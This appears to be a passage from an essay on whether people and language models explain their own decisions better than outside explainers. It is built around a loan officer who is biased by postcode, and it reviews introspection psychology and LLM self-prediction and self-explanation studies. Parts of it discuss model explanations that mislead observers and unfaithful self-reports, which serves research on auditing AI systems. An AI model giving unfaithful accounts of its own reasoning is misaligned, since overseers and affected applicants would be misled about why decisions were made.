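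Most of this calls for better experiments. The tester can run each application many times and compare rates. If the model refuses the original letter in 17 of 20 runs and the altered one in 4, the refusal rate has dropped from 85% to 20%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. She can also make trivial edits as a control, to see how often any change reverses a decision. Taking the altered cases from real records addresses much of the worry about artificial ones. If a model keeps its answer after the tester removes the words its explanation cites, that is evidence against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note.

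Some of these complaints don't apply to the lender's case. The toy scoring model gives the same answer every time, and its input has no punctuation that could change the result. With a separate explainer, asking for an explanation also doesn't disturb the decision, because the tester asks a different program.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would prefer researchers to ask whether explanations help people act, but they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The woman who spends three years clearing her debts can act on her explanation, but doing so doesn't help her because the explanation is unfaithful.

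### When the decision-maker is a person

Most tests that work on the scoring model don't work on the loan officer, because a tester can't rerun his decision, train a copy of him with a hidden rule, or switch off his fear of the district.

The prediction test remains the most usable, because it can use decisions he hasn't made yet. The Companion writes its account of how he decides, and the tester seals it. Two groups of observers then predict his next hundred decisions from the applications alone. Both groups have read the same sample of his old files, and one has also read the account. The tester can calculate the gain as before. The decision-maker mustn't see the account until the hundred decisions are in, or he may change his habits. His own explanation can go through the same test, so that the two accounts can be compared fairly.

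The choice of observers probably matters. Hase and colleagues found that people were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, by about 13 percentage points on average. An account of the officer could therefore look worse than it is if only language models read it. The study's questions were about common sense and the meaning of sentences, though, so the same gap may not hold for loans.

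It is harder to test whether the postcode influenced an officer's decision. The tester could add pairs of matching applications to the officer's work, months apart, with different postcodes and with names and small details changed to disguise the match. This would take patience and the employer's consent, and the officer might still recognize a pair. The tester could instead send one version of an application to fifty officers and the other version to another fifty. That would show whether postcodes affect officers on average, but this officer may be one of those they don't affect.

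She can't change how he thinks, but she can control what information he sees. If the lender hides postcodes for three months and he begins to approve people from the district at the same rate as similar applicants elsewhere, the postcode probably caused the earlier difference. If the difference remains, he may be recognizing the district from the street or an employer's name.

The officer will also be inconsistent, perhaps more so at the end of the week, and this limits how well any explanation can predict his decisions. The tester could roughly estimate that limit by giving him old applications again in disguised form. Even with all this evidence, she learns only how he usually decides. With the scoring model, she can change one entry in the woman's application and establish what the refusal depended on, but with the officer she has to infer this from his other decisions, and he may have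 departed from his habits when he read the woman's file.

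## Whether people know their own reasons better than observers do

The tester's job would be easier if the officer could tell her why he refused the woman. Wilks's argument from equal opacity assumes that he can't, because people don't know the real reasons for much of what they do. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by influencing people's choices and then asking them what influenced them.

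Even a correct answer wouldn't prove that the officer had privileged access to his own mind, because a stranger who knew how lending usually works might have given the same answer. Psychologists have therefore also compared people's accounts of their choices with observers' guesses.

### Causes that people missed

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

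In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and then answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. The pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

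People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it made the extract more moving.

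Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which may have biased their results. But they also report that they predicted what would influence people no better than people reported it afterwards. Most of the things they expected to matter had no effect.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause one like it, not by remembering how they made it. If someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests, they suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. The loan officer may likewise cite high debts because they are a plausible reason to refuse a loan, whether or not they affected his decision.

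### Observers who guessed the same

If people explain their choices by judging what is plausible, someone who wasn't there should give much the same explanation. Nisbett and Wilson describe how Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was going to meet the reader. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how the facts had affected her ratings.

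Observers never saw the file. They answered general questions, such as how much someone's good looks would affect their liking for her. The researchers then compared both groups' answers with the true effects, which they found by comparing average ratings with and without each fact. A correlation of 1 in this table means perfect agreement, and 0 means none:

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
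|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Everybody knows that a good academic record suggests intelligence. On the other three judgments, the readers' reports were nearly worthless, and the observers did no better.

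The observers made the same mistakes as the people explaining their own judgments, so the result is at least as bad for outside explainers as it is for introspection. An explainer trained on what people usually say, as the Frogger networks were, would be in the same position as those observers. Nisbett and Bellows found the true effects only by giving different files to different people. An outsider needs that kind of experimental evidence to understand the officer's reasons better than the officer does.

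### What the critics found

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller, two psychologists who replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978, doubted that the stockings' position had caused anyone to choose the pair on the right. Newell and Shanks (2014) developed the argument in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Shoppers usually examine a row of goods from left to right. If they prefer each pair that is no worse than the one before, they end up with the last of four identical pairs. On this account, they judged quality at every step, so they were truthful when they gave quality as their reason. Newell and Shanks compare them to a woman who sees one flat a day from Monday and chooses Thursday's, and nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

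This may well be how the shoppers chose, but it doesn't make their denials harmless. If the stockings had been in a different order, the same rule would have led them to a different pair. Suppose a loan officer compares each application with the previous one, and a woman's application follows an excellent one. He could truthfully say that he refused her because her application was weak, but she would still want to know that it would have passed if it had followed a weaker one.

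Newell and Shanks also separate the information that triggers a decision from the earlier events that put that information in someone's mind. A diner who orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy knows her reason, even if she has forgotten that her mother told her so. By this standard, an officer who refuses people from a district because he thinks it is risky can know his reason without remembering the default that first worried him. The officer in the invented example doesn't meet even this easier standard, because he gives the woman's debts as his reason.

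A commentator on Newell and Shanks objected that the stocking study tested introspection under "degraded conditions". The pairs were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of them, and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Testing introspection this way is like testing colour vision in poor light. People might report their reasons quite accurately when they have some.

The commentary extends the warning to hard cases, in which the reasons don't clearly favour either option, and to cases in which emotion affects the choice. The woman's application is probably both, since she has a modest income and sizeable debts, and the officer is afraid of lending in her district. He might give an accurate reason for refusing somebody with no income, but that applicant would have little need for an explanation.

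Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, had defined causes so that people couldn't have access to them, and had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They thought that several of the studies had used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to their own mental processes. One weakness of Nisbett and Bellows's design is that each correlation compares average answers about only five facts. An average can show that the spilled coffee lowered the group's opinion of the applicant, but not whether the readers who blamed the coffee were the ones it had influenced. Newell and Shanks add that in several later experiments people predicted their own responses better than observers could.

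### Defending a choice one did not make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but found that no research programme had continued its work. They had already devised a way to show that the reasons people gave for a choice were false without first establishing what caused the choice.

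In the first choice blindness experiment, published in 2005, people looked at two photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time. Even counting suspicions mentioned only after the experiment, 70% went unnoticed. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have been their reasons for choosing.

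Psychologists call this choice blindness, and it extends beyond faces to moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. The researchers secretly reversed two of each person's answers before asking about them. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just written.

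A tester could hand the loan officer a file he had approved, now marked as a refusal, and ask him to explain the decision. If he said the applicant's debts were too high, she would know that he can give this reason when it played no part in his decision. She wouldn't know that the reason was false when he gave it for loans he really had refused.

The finding may also depend on how much the choice mattered to people. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) connects false explanations with decisions people had little basis for, and notes that in other experiments people have reported what drove their decisions fairly accurately. People who barely prefer one face to another have little to remember about why they chose it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) adds that people may start to prefer the option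 they were tricked into defending. An invented reason could then affect the next choice even though it played no part in the first.

Refugees who apply for asylum in the UK have much more to lose than a shopper if they can't explain themselves. According to *Thinking About Thinking* (2026), officials must give them a chance to explain inconsistencies in their accounts, but an honest applicant may not know why he remembered one detail and forgot another. If he guesses, the official may think he is lying.

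### People who did know

Recent experiments on ordinary choices give a much better picture of self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. In two of them, people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described in a table by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights calculated from their choices.

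The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights implied by their choices was 0.80 in the first study and 0.86 in the second. It was 0.57 in the third study, in which people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

Morris and colleagues think that many earlier studies underestimated how well people know their own reasons because they assumed that everyone weighs all the features and adds up the results. Only 40% of their participants did so. The others took shortcuts. About half of the people choosing homes, for example, decided by a single feature. A single feature is easy to report, but when the researchers left these people out, the average correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People reported their shortcuts less accurately. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17%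 expected from guessing.

The researchers also recruited observers. Each saw all the choices that one person had made and earned more money for describing that person's method accurately. The original participants earned nothing extra for accuracy, but they still described their own methods more accurately than the observers did. For homes, their average correlation was 0.80 and the observers' was about 0.63. For films, the figures were 0.57 and about 0.32.

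So people had an advantage over observers who had seen exactly what they chose. It might have come from introspection, or from other things they knew about themselves, such as having once hated living in a small flat. Morris and colleagues doubt the second explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films gave no better reports, and observers close in age and background to the person they were describing did no better than other observers. They accept that this doesn't rule it out.

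The results surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 of them, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, predicting 0.32 on average.

Wilks's premise is therefore too broad, though the officer's situation differs from these experiments in ways that probably make self-knowledge harder. The participants chose from a clear table of features and had been told to pay attention to how they chose. They also had no reason to be ashamed of preferences such as wanting a bigger kitchen. Morris and colleagues warn that in choices about other people, someone may not want to know about their own biases, or may know and not admit it. Because the lender's policy forbids using postcodes, the officer has reason both to avoid knowing that a postcode influenced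 a decision and not to admit it.

His confidence wouldn't help the tester decide whether to believe him. Some participants reported their weights almost perfectly while others did worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight didn't predict who would be accurate.

### The officer's policy as an equation

Morris and colleagues took the true weights from a program that saw only the choices. Human observers who saw the same choices estimated the weights less accurately than the people who had made them. Nobody could do better than the program, because its weights were the standard for everyone else. The program was in effect a separate explainer. Psychologists have used simpler ones for decades, in a method they call policy capturing or judgement analysis.

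To capture a policy, a researcher collects one person's judgments of many cases and the information the person had about each case, which psychologists call cues. The researcher then uses regression, a statistical technique, to find the weights on the cues that best reproduce the judgments.

Suppose the tester writes eight applications that cover every combination of two incomes, two levels of debt and two districts. She asks the officer to score each from 0 to 100, and he lends to anyone who gets at least 55:

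| Income | Debts | District | His score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £12,000 | Listed | 28 | refusal |
| £30,000 | None | Listed | 37 | refusal |
| £40,000 | £12,000 | Listed | 47 | refusal |
| £40,000 | None | Listed | 48 | refusal |
| £30,000 | £12,000 | Across the river | 62 | approval |
| £30,000 | None | Across the river | 63 | approval |
| £40,000 | £12,000 | Across the river | 73 | approval |
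| £40,000 | None | Across the river | 82 | approval |

Because the applications are balanced, each weight is just the difference between two averages. The four applicants from across the river average 70 and the four from the listed district average 40, so the district is worth 30 points. The higher income is worth 15 points (62.5 − 47.5), and having no debts is worth 5 (57.5 − 52.5). This gives an equation for his policy:

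predicted score = 30 + 15 (if income is £40,000) + 5 (if no debts) + 30 (if across the river)

Each prediction is within 2 points of his real score. Real files are never this balanced, so a computer would choose the weights for them that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

The three weights add up to 50, so the district accounts for 60% of the total, income for 30% and debts for 10%. If the officer says the district is 10% of his decision, income 40% and debts 50%, his stated policy doesn't match his fitted one.

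The tester should be careful how she explains this to the woman. Income affects the officer's scores, but nobody from the listed district reached 55, so the district alone determined who got a loan across these eight applications. If the woman heard that income made up 30% of his policy, she might look for a better-paid job, but he would still refuse her if she earned £40,000.

### When stated and fitted policies differ

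Early studies of this kind mostly used clinical psychologists, who made diagnoses from test scores, and stockbrokers, who judged shares. In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the studies that compared stated weights with fitted ones and found serious discrepancies in all of them. Nisbett and Wilson were struck instead that almost all the studies found some agreement, more than they had seen nearly anywhere else.

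Nisbett and Wilson didn't take this as evidence of introspection, because clinicians and stockbrokers learn formal rules about what should affect their judgments and could recite them before seeing a case. They proposed asking a stockbroker how much weight he and his neighbour each give to different factors. If his answers about the neighbour predict his own judgments as well as his answers about himself do, he has shown only that he knows the rules of his trade.

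This suggests that a loan officer will be right about his reasons as long as he follows his training, because it taught him to consider income and debts. His account should be least reliable when he departs from that training, which is also when an applicant has most to complain about.

Doctors show a similar pattern. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, fitted a separate policy to each family doctor's prescriptions and estimates of patients' risk of heart disease. The doctors tended to exaggerate the importance of certain cues. She rejected two explanations for this, that the doctors knew their policies but couldn't put them into words and that the statistical method had created the mismatch between stated and fitted policies. The doctors' stated policies resembled the cues they looked at more than the cues that affected their judgments.

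That could explain the officer's mistake even if he is being honest. If he turns to the page of debts first and reads it closely every time, he will remember doing so and naturally think the debts strongly affect his decisions. He may glance at the address and never think about it again.

People who can't describe their policy may still recognize it. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own policies from sets that included other doctors' policies. They were no better at recognizing the policies they had stated than the ones a statistical program had fitted to their prescriptions. If their descriptions had contained private knowledge that the fitted policies missed, the doctors would probably have recognized them more easily.

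A mismatch doesn't always show that the person is wrong. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that these studies compare two reconstructions, the policy a statistician infers and the one the judge describes. Either could be faulty. Perhaps the officer ignores debts below £10,000 and becomes very strict above £20,000. An equation that gives every £1,000 of debt the same weight would misrepresent his policy, even if he described it correctly. Morris and colleagues treat their figures as a minimum because any error in their models would make people look less accurate than they were.

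### Good predictions from the wrong cause

Harries says a fitted policy describes judgments "paramorphically", an old term meaning that it reproduces a person's judgments without necessarily copying the thinking behind them.

Suppose another officer distrusts a loan broker, so he refuses everyone who applies through that broker and approves everyone else. He never looks at addresses. Of 100 applicants from the listed district, 90 used the broker, but only 10 of 100 from across the river did. The bank's records list applicants' addresses but not their brokers. A program that inferred his policy from these records would produce the rule that he refuses people from the listed district, and this rule would correctly predict 180 of his 200 decisions.

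A woman from the district who had used the broker would conclude from this program that she was refused the loan because of her address. But if she moved across the river and applied through the same broker, the officer would refuse her again because he dislikes the broker. He knows this, so asking him would have been better.

More files of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, because the program can't give a weight to a cue that nobody recorded. The tester would have to send the officer applications that came through the same broker from different addresses. But she would first need to suspect that the broker influenced his decisions, and the officer may be the only person who could tell her that.

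### Which decisions leave room for an outsider

An outside explainer is most useful when somebody makes many similar decisions, such as those on loans, prescriptions or job shortlists, from information that someone else can record and vary. Its advantage is greatest for influences that people find implausible or would rather not have, such as the order of the files or an applicant's address, because a loan officer's own theory of how he decides will tend to leave these out. Delay also strengthens the case for an outside explainer. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to become more stereotyped over time, so a reason that the officer writes in a letter three weeks later deserves less trust than one he gives straight away.

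An outsider has much less room to improve on a person's own explanation when that person has just made a deliberate choice between clearly described options. A woman who has chosen a flat can probably explain her choice better than a friend who watched her. A fitted model might match her, but Morris and colleagues needed 100 choices from each person to get reliable weights, and most people choose far fewer flats than that.

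An outside observer is at the greatest disadvantage when a decision happens only once. Suppose the lender's director closes a branch. The observer has no earlier closures from which to infer her policy, and can't give her the same decision again with one fact changed. She may be wrong about why she closed it, and minutes and emails might show that. But without such records, an observer could only judge which reasons sound plausible, as the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment did, while the director knows which reasons she considered.

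## Whether a language model explains itself better than another model can

Morris and colleagues found that people described their choices better than observers did, but couldn't rule out that this was only because people remembered more about themselves. Researchers can come closer to ruling this out with language models, because they control what each model learns about the decision-maker. They can teach an outside model thousands of facts about the decision-making model, then test whether that model still describes itself better.

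### The test

Suppose the lender uses a language model, A, to make decisions and might use another company's model, B, to explain them. A tester takes thousands of old applications, changes one detail in each and reruns A to see whether the decision changes. She then fine-tunes both models on the results, training each to answer questions such as "Would A have approved this applicant at another address?" Finally, she asks both models about applications neither has seen.

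If A answers 80% correctly and B 70%, A seems to have used information about itself that the examples didn't contain, which would be privileged access. A lender that relied on B for explanations would then get worse ones. If both score 80%, B can learn whatever A can report, so the lender loses no accuracy by using B and may prefer it because B had no part in the refusal.

B might also lose just because it is a weaker model. The tester can guard against this by swapping the roles, so that both models also learn to predict B, or by choosing a B that is generally stronger than A.

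Even a clear win for A would be limited evidence that models explain themselves better, because B can't rerun A in this test, and rerunning A is an outside explainer's best tool. An explainer that can resubmit the woman's application with a new postcode can see what A does instead of predicting it. A's advantage matters most when reruns are too expensive or when nobody knows which of many details to change.

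### Models that predicted themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for this test with questions about very short answers. A model might be asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u". Other questions were whether the number it gave would be even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

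Before they were trained to predict their own answers, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After 30,000 examples, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on new tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time after training on the same number of examples about it. With the roles swapped, Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000. The exception was GPT-3.5, whose advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

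Llama was also better than GPT-4o at estimating the probabilities of Llama's answers. If a model says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal, it should say "a" 70% of the time when asked what the second letter of its answer would be. On this kind of question, Llama's average error was 8.7 percentage points after training on its own answers, while GPT-4o's was 21.3 after training on Llama's answers. The training examples included only the most likely answers, without their probabilities.

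Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from another model, which also changed how it answered other questions. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although no training example had described the new behaviour.

They suspect that a model does this by internally working out the answer it would give and then reading off the letter. This would explain why models failed to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, since that would require simulating much more text. But a model that works this way can predict what it would do without being able to report why. The loan officer could likewise predict that he would refuse somebody and still wrongly believe that debts were the reason.

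The woman wants to know what affected the decision, and the advantage disappeared on questions of that kind. An earlier version of the paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), reports that a model was no better than other models at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway its answers.

### Describing the computation itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe their internal workings as well as their answers. They used three tasks and took the correct answers from outside experiments, never from the model's own word:

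- **Features.** A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that responds to one kind of input. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the explainer should describe it as city names. The correct descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a catalogue of such features.
- **Replaced activations.** A model completes "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and run it again. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
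- **Removed hints.** A model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: B". The researchers delete the hint and run the model again, and the explainer has to predict the result. This is the closest of the three to moving the woman across the river.

They also measured how well a description of a feature predicted when the model's activations would be strong, with 100 as a perfect score. On a set of ordinary activations, unlike those used in training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 when it explained itself. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model of about the same size, scored 21.1. Llama-3.1-70B, almost nine times as large, scored 12.6.

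Much of that gap arose because activations that represent "city names" in one model represent nothing in particular in another. After Li and colleagues trained a converter between the two models' activations, the large Llama's score rose from 12.6 to 33.8. On features from the catalogue that were new to the explainers, it rose from 39.5 to 45.2, about the same as the small model's 45.1. On this task, the small model's predecessor, Llama-3-8B, explained the small model about as well as the small model explained itself. It scored 49.3 without a converter, which was not significantly different from the small model's own score.

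Self-explanation needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing its own features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score for describing Llama's features, and Qwen's final score was lower. A lender that could run only a few tests would benefit from this.

The other tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong, so their results can stand beside those of Binder and colleagues:

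| Task | Model explained | Its own accuracy | Another model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of short answers (Binder and colleagues) | Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of short answers (Binder and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Replaced activations (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Replaced activations (Li and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% (Qwen3-8B) |
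| Removed hints (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) |
| Removed hints (Li and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2% | 33.1% (Qwen3-8B) |

In the last row, Qwen explained Llama's decisions better than Llama did. Li and colleagues still count the hint task as evidence of privileged access, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other. They add that a large difference in general ability can outweigh this advantage. This is a reasonable argument that being the decision-maker helps, but a lender that used Llama would still get better explanations of Llama's decisions from Qwen.

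To be counted as correct in the table, the explainer must give the new answer as well as say whether the answer changes. On the simpler question of whether removing the hint changes Llama's answer, Llama and Qwen scored about the same (58 and 59). This comparison is more relevant to an applicant who wants to know whether her postcode changed the decision.

### Borrowed explanations

Mayne and colleagues ran their comparison without training any model to explain. The 7,000 altered cases in their prediction test came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs.

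The models' explanations helped observers far more in some fields than in others. The gain averaged 42.8% of the possible improvement for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. A very small Qwen model had the highest rate, at 15.1%. Among the large commercial models, GPT-5.2's rate was 7.7%.

When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead observers if the altered case changed a person's education or occupation, but no more likely if it changed race or sex. Mayne and colleagues think that most of these failures come from the difficulty of describing a complicated judgment, not from an attempt to hide bias. This is mildly reassuring about the lending model, though that model, unlike these, had a policy it could break.

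Researchers tested for privileged access by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped observers more in all five families. The advantage was largest for GPT-5, whose gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% with the other models' explanations, and smallest for Gemma 3, whose gain fell from 35.0% to 33.2%. Part of the advantage might come from the private reasoning that many models write before they answer and can consult when they explain themselves. The Gemma models don't write any, so their small advantage must have another source.

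The borrowed explanations therefore provided about nine-tenths of the gain, even though each came from another model explaining its own answer. It is as if the woman had asked why this officer refused her and got her answer from an officer at another bank who had also refused her. Most of what helped the observers must have been information about the case, or about how such decisions are usually made.

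Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the rival model had seen only one case and one answer. A separate explainer for the lender would have read thousands of the lender's decisions and could rerun some of them. It might well make up the missing tenth.

### The same model or a similar one

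A more basic objection to any comparison between unrelated models is that A may predict its own behavior better than B does only because B learned from different data and works differently. Similarly, an officer who trained at the same branch as the woman's officer would probably predict his decisions better than a stranger would, without any access to his mind. A fair test would therefore compare A with a model almost identical to it.

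Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test around this objection. They used 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started. One experiment used pairs of sentences in which only one sentence was grammatical. A model's actual preference was the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities it gave them:

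actual preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Its stated preference came from its answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" Song and colleagues then correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's actual ones, its own included. In simplified form, they fitted this equation to the results:

correlation = a + b × similarity of the two models + c × (1 if they are the same model, 0 if not)

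If similarity is all that matters, b will be positive and c will be zero. Privileged access would make c positive as well. In the first experiment, b was positive, but there was no sign that c was. If anything, models agreed with themselves slightly less than their similarity predicted. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result. Some of its texts were nonsense or random strings of words, where the models couldn't agree simply because they all knew the right answer.

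Song and colleagues did not train any of the models to report on themselves, and they accept that larger or commercial models might do better. In the grammar experiment, stated and actual preferences also correlated only weakly, at no more than 0.25 even within one model. Models whose reports reflect their preferences so weakly may still have some privileged access that training would bring out.

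In 2026, other researchers tried the trained version of the test on behaviour closer to everyday use. An AI agent searched ordinary conversations for surprising replies, then edited the prompts until it found what had caused each one. In one case, a model kept misreading a simple computer function because two of the function's parameters had misleading names. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether a given edit would change a reply. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. Both were about as accurate as a far stronger model that had only read the conversations.

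### Explanations that follow the behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves. Suppose that on Monday the lending model refuses people because of their postcodes, and the tester starts training it on explanations of that day's decisions. By Friday, the training has changed the model so that it no longer considers postcodes. If someone then asks it about the woman's application, it could describe how the model worked on Monday, as all its training examples did, or how it works now.

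Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that under certain conditions it will describe Friday's. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its response would change if they removed or altered part of its input. On one task this was a hint in an exam question. On another, the model judged people's conduct in stories told in the first or third person, and on a third, it decided whether to refuse a request from somebody with a stated role, such as a teacher. The training tried to minimize a total of two terms:

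total = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The number λ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, but the behaviour still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, Qwen's explanations fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for the stories and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. When they set λ to zero, the behaviour drifted further, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

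Their main hypothesis is that the training explanations must stay close enough to what the model currently does. To test it, they rewrote the explanations at every step so that a chosen share was true of the current model. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were true, and the explanations became poor at 60% or below.

The training explanations needn't describe the model being trained, however. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen only on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored its explanations against its own behaviour. The correct explanations for the two models agreed on only 53% of the examples. Qwen's explanations still matched its current behaviour better than they matched the behaviour of Llama or the original Qwen, although their accuracy was 69%, compared with 88% after training on explanations of Qwen.

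So 70% can't be a minimum for every kind of error. Llama's false explanations may have been less disruptive because they presumably followed a pattern, while those in the earlier experiment were random. Guo and colleagues also report evidence that their hypothesis is incomplete, from an experiment that varied the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model.

The model's explanations seem to be coupled to the process that produces its behaviour. When the researchers replaced activations at various points in the model, replacements that shifted its answers also tended to shift its explanations, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the term that restrained the model's behaviour, the correlation was 0.53. Moore and Paris wanted expert systems to draw explanations from the same source as decisions, and this result is a step towards that.

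These experiments don't show that Qwen would explain itself better than an outside model would, because no outside model learned about Qwen's current behaviour. They do show that a coupled model can keep its explanations up to date without new examples, an advantage that a comparison at a single point in time would miss. An outside explainer trained on the lender's decisions in January may be wrong by June. A separate explainer that reruns the lending model can also keep up, but the reruns cost money. Each of Guo and colleagues' models also dealt with only one kind of cue, while a lender's model would face hundreds.

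### How far the results fit together

Many of the results are consistent with one another if explanations improve with the explainer's similarity to the decision-maker. Binder and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues never compared a model with a nearly identical one, so similarity could account for the advantages they found. Song and colleagues did make that comparison and found no advantage. Llama-3.1-8B's predecessor also described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did.

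Training explains some of the remaining difference between the results. Binder and colleagues' models could hardly predict their own behaviour until they were trained to, so it isn't surprising that the models in the grammar experiment, which had no such training, failed.

A model's advantage in explaining itself also depends on the type of fact. It is better placed to explain its own activations because, unlike another model, it doesn't have to translate them. It also has an advantage in predicting the first few letters of its answers, perhaps because it can work them out internally.

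Results conflict on whether a model is better than another model at identifying what caused its own decisions. Binder and colleagues found no advantage when the cause was a hint, while Li and colleagues found a very large one for Qwen and the reverse for Llama. Neither Qwen nor Llama had any advantage when the cause was an edit to an everyday prompt. The edits were more varied than the hints, which might account for the difference, but nobody has shown that it does. Both studies that compared Qwen and Llama on this question used versions with about 8 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards.

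Unfortunately, this is the woman's question. She would do better to ask Qwen if the lending model were Llama. Qwen might also be the better choice if it were the lending model, but its predictions about removed hints were wrong more than a third of the time. Deleting the hint and running the model again, which is how the predictions were graded, is more reliable than asking either model.

### A copy that only explains

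The lender could also copy its model, leave the original to make the decisions, and train the copy to explain them. Li and colleagues likewise left the model they wanted explained unchanged and trained only the explainer, which began as a copy of that model in their self-explanation experiments. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly self-explanation, because the training changes the copy. But it avoids the problem that Guo and colleagues had to control, because training the copy to explain cannot change the lender's decisions.

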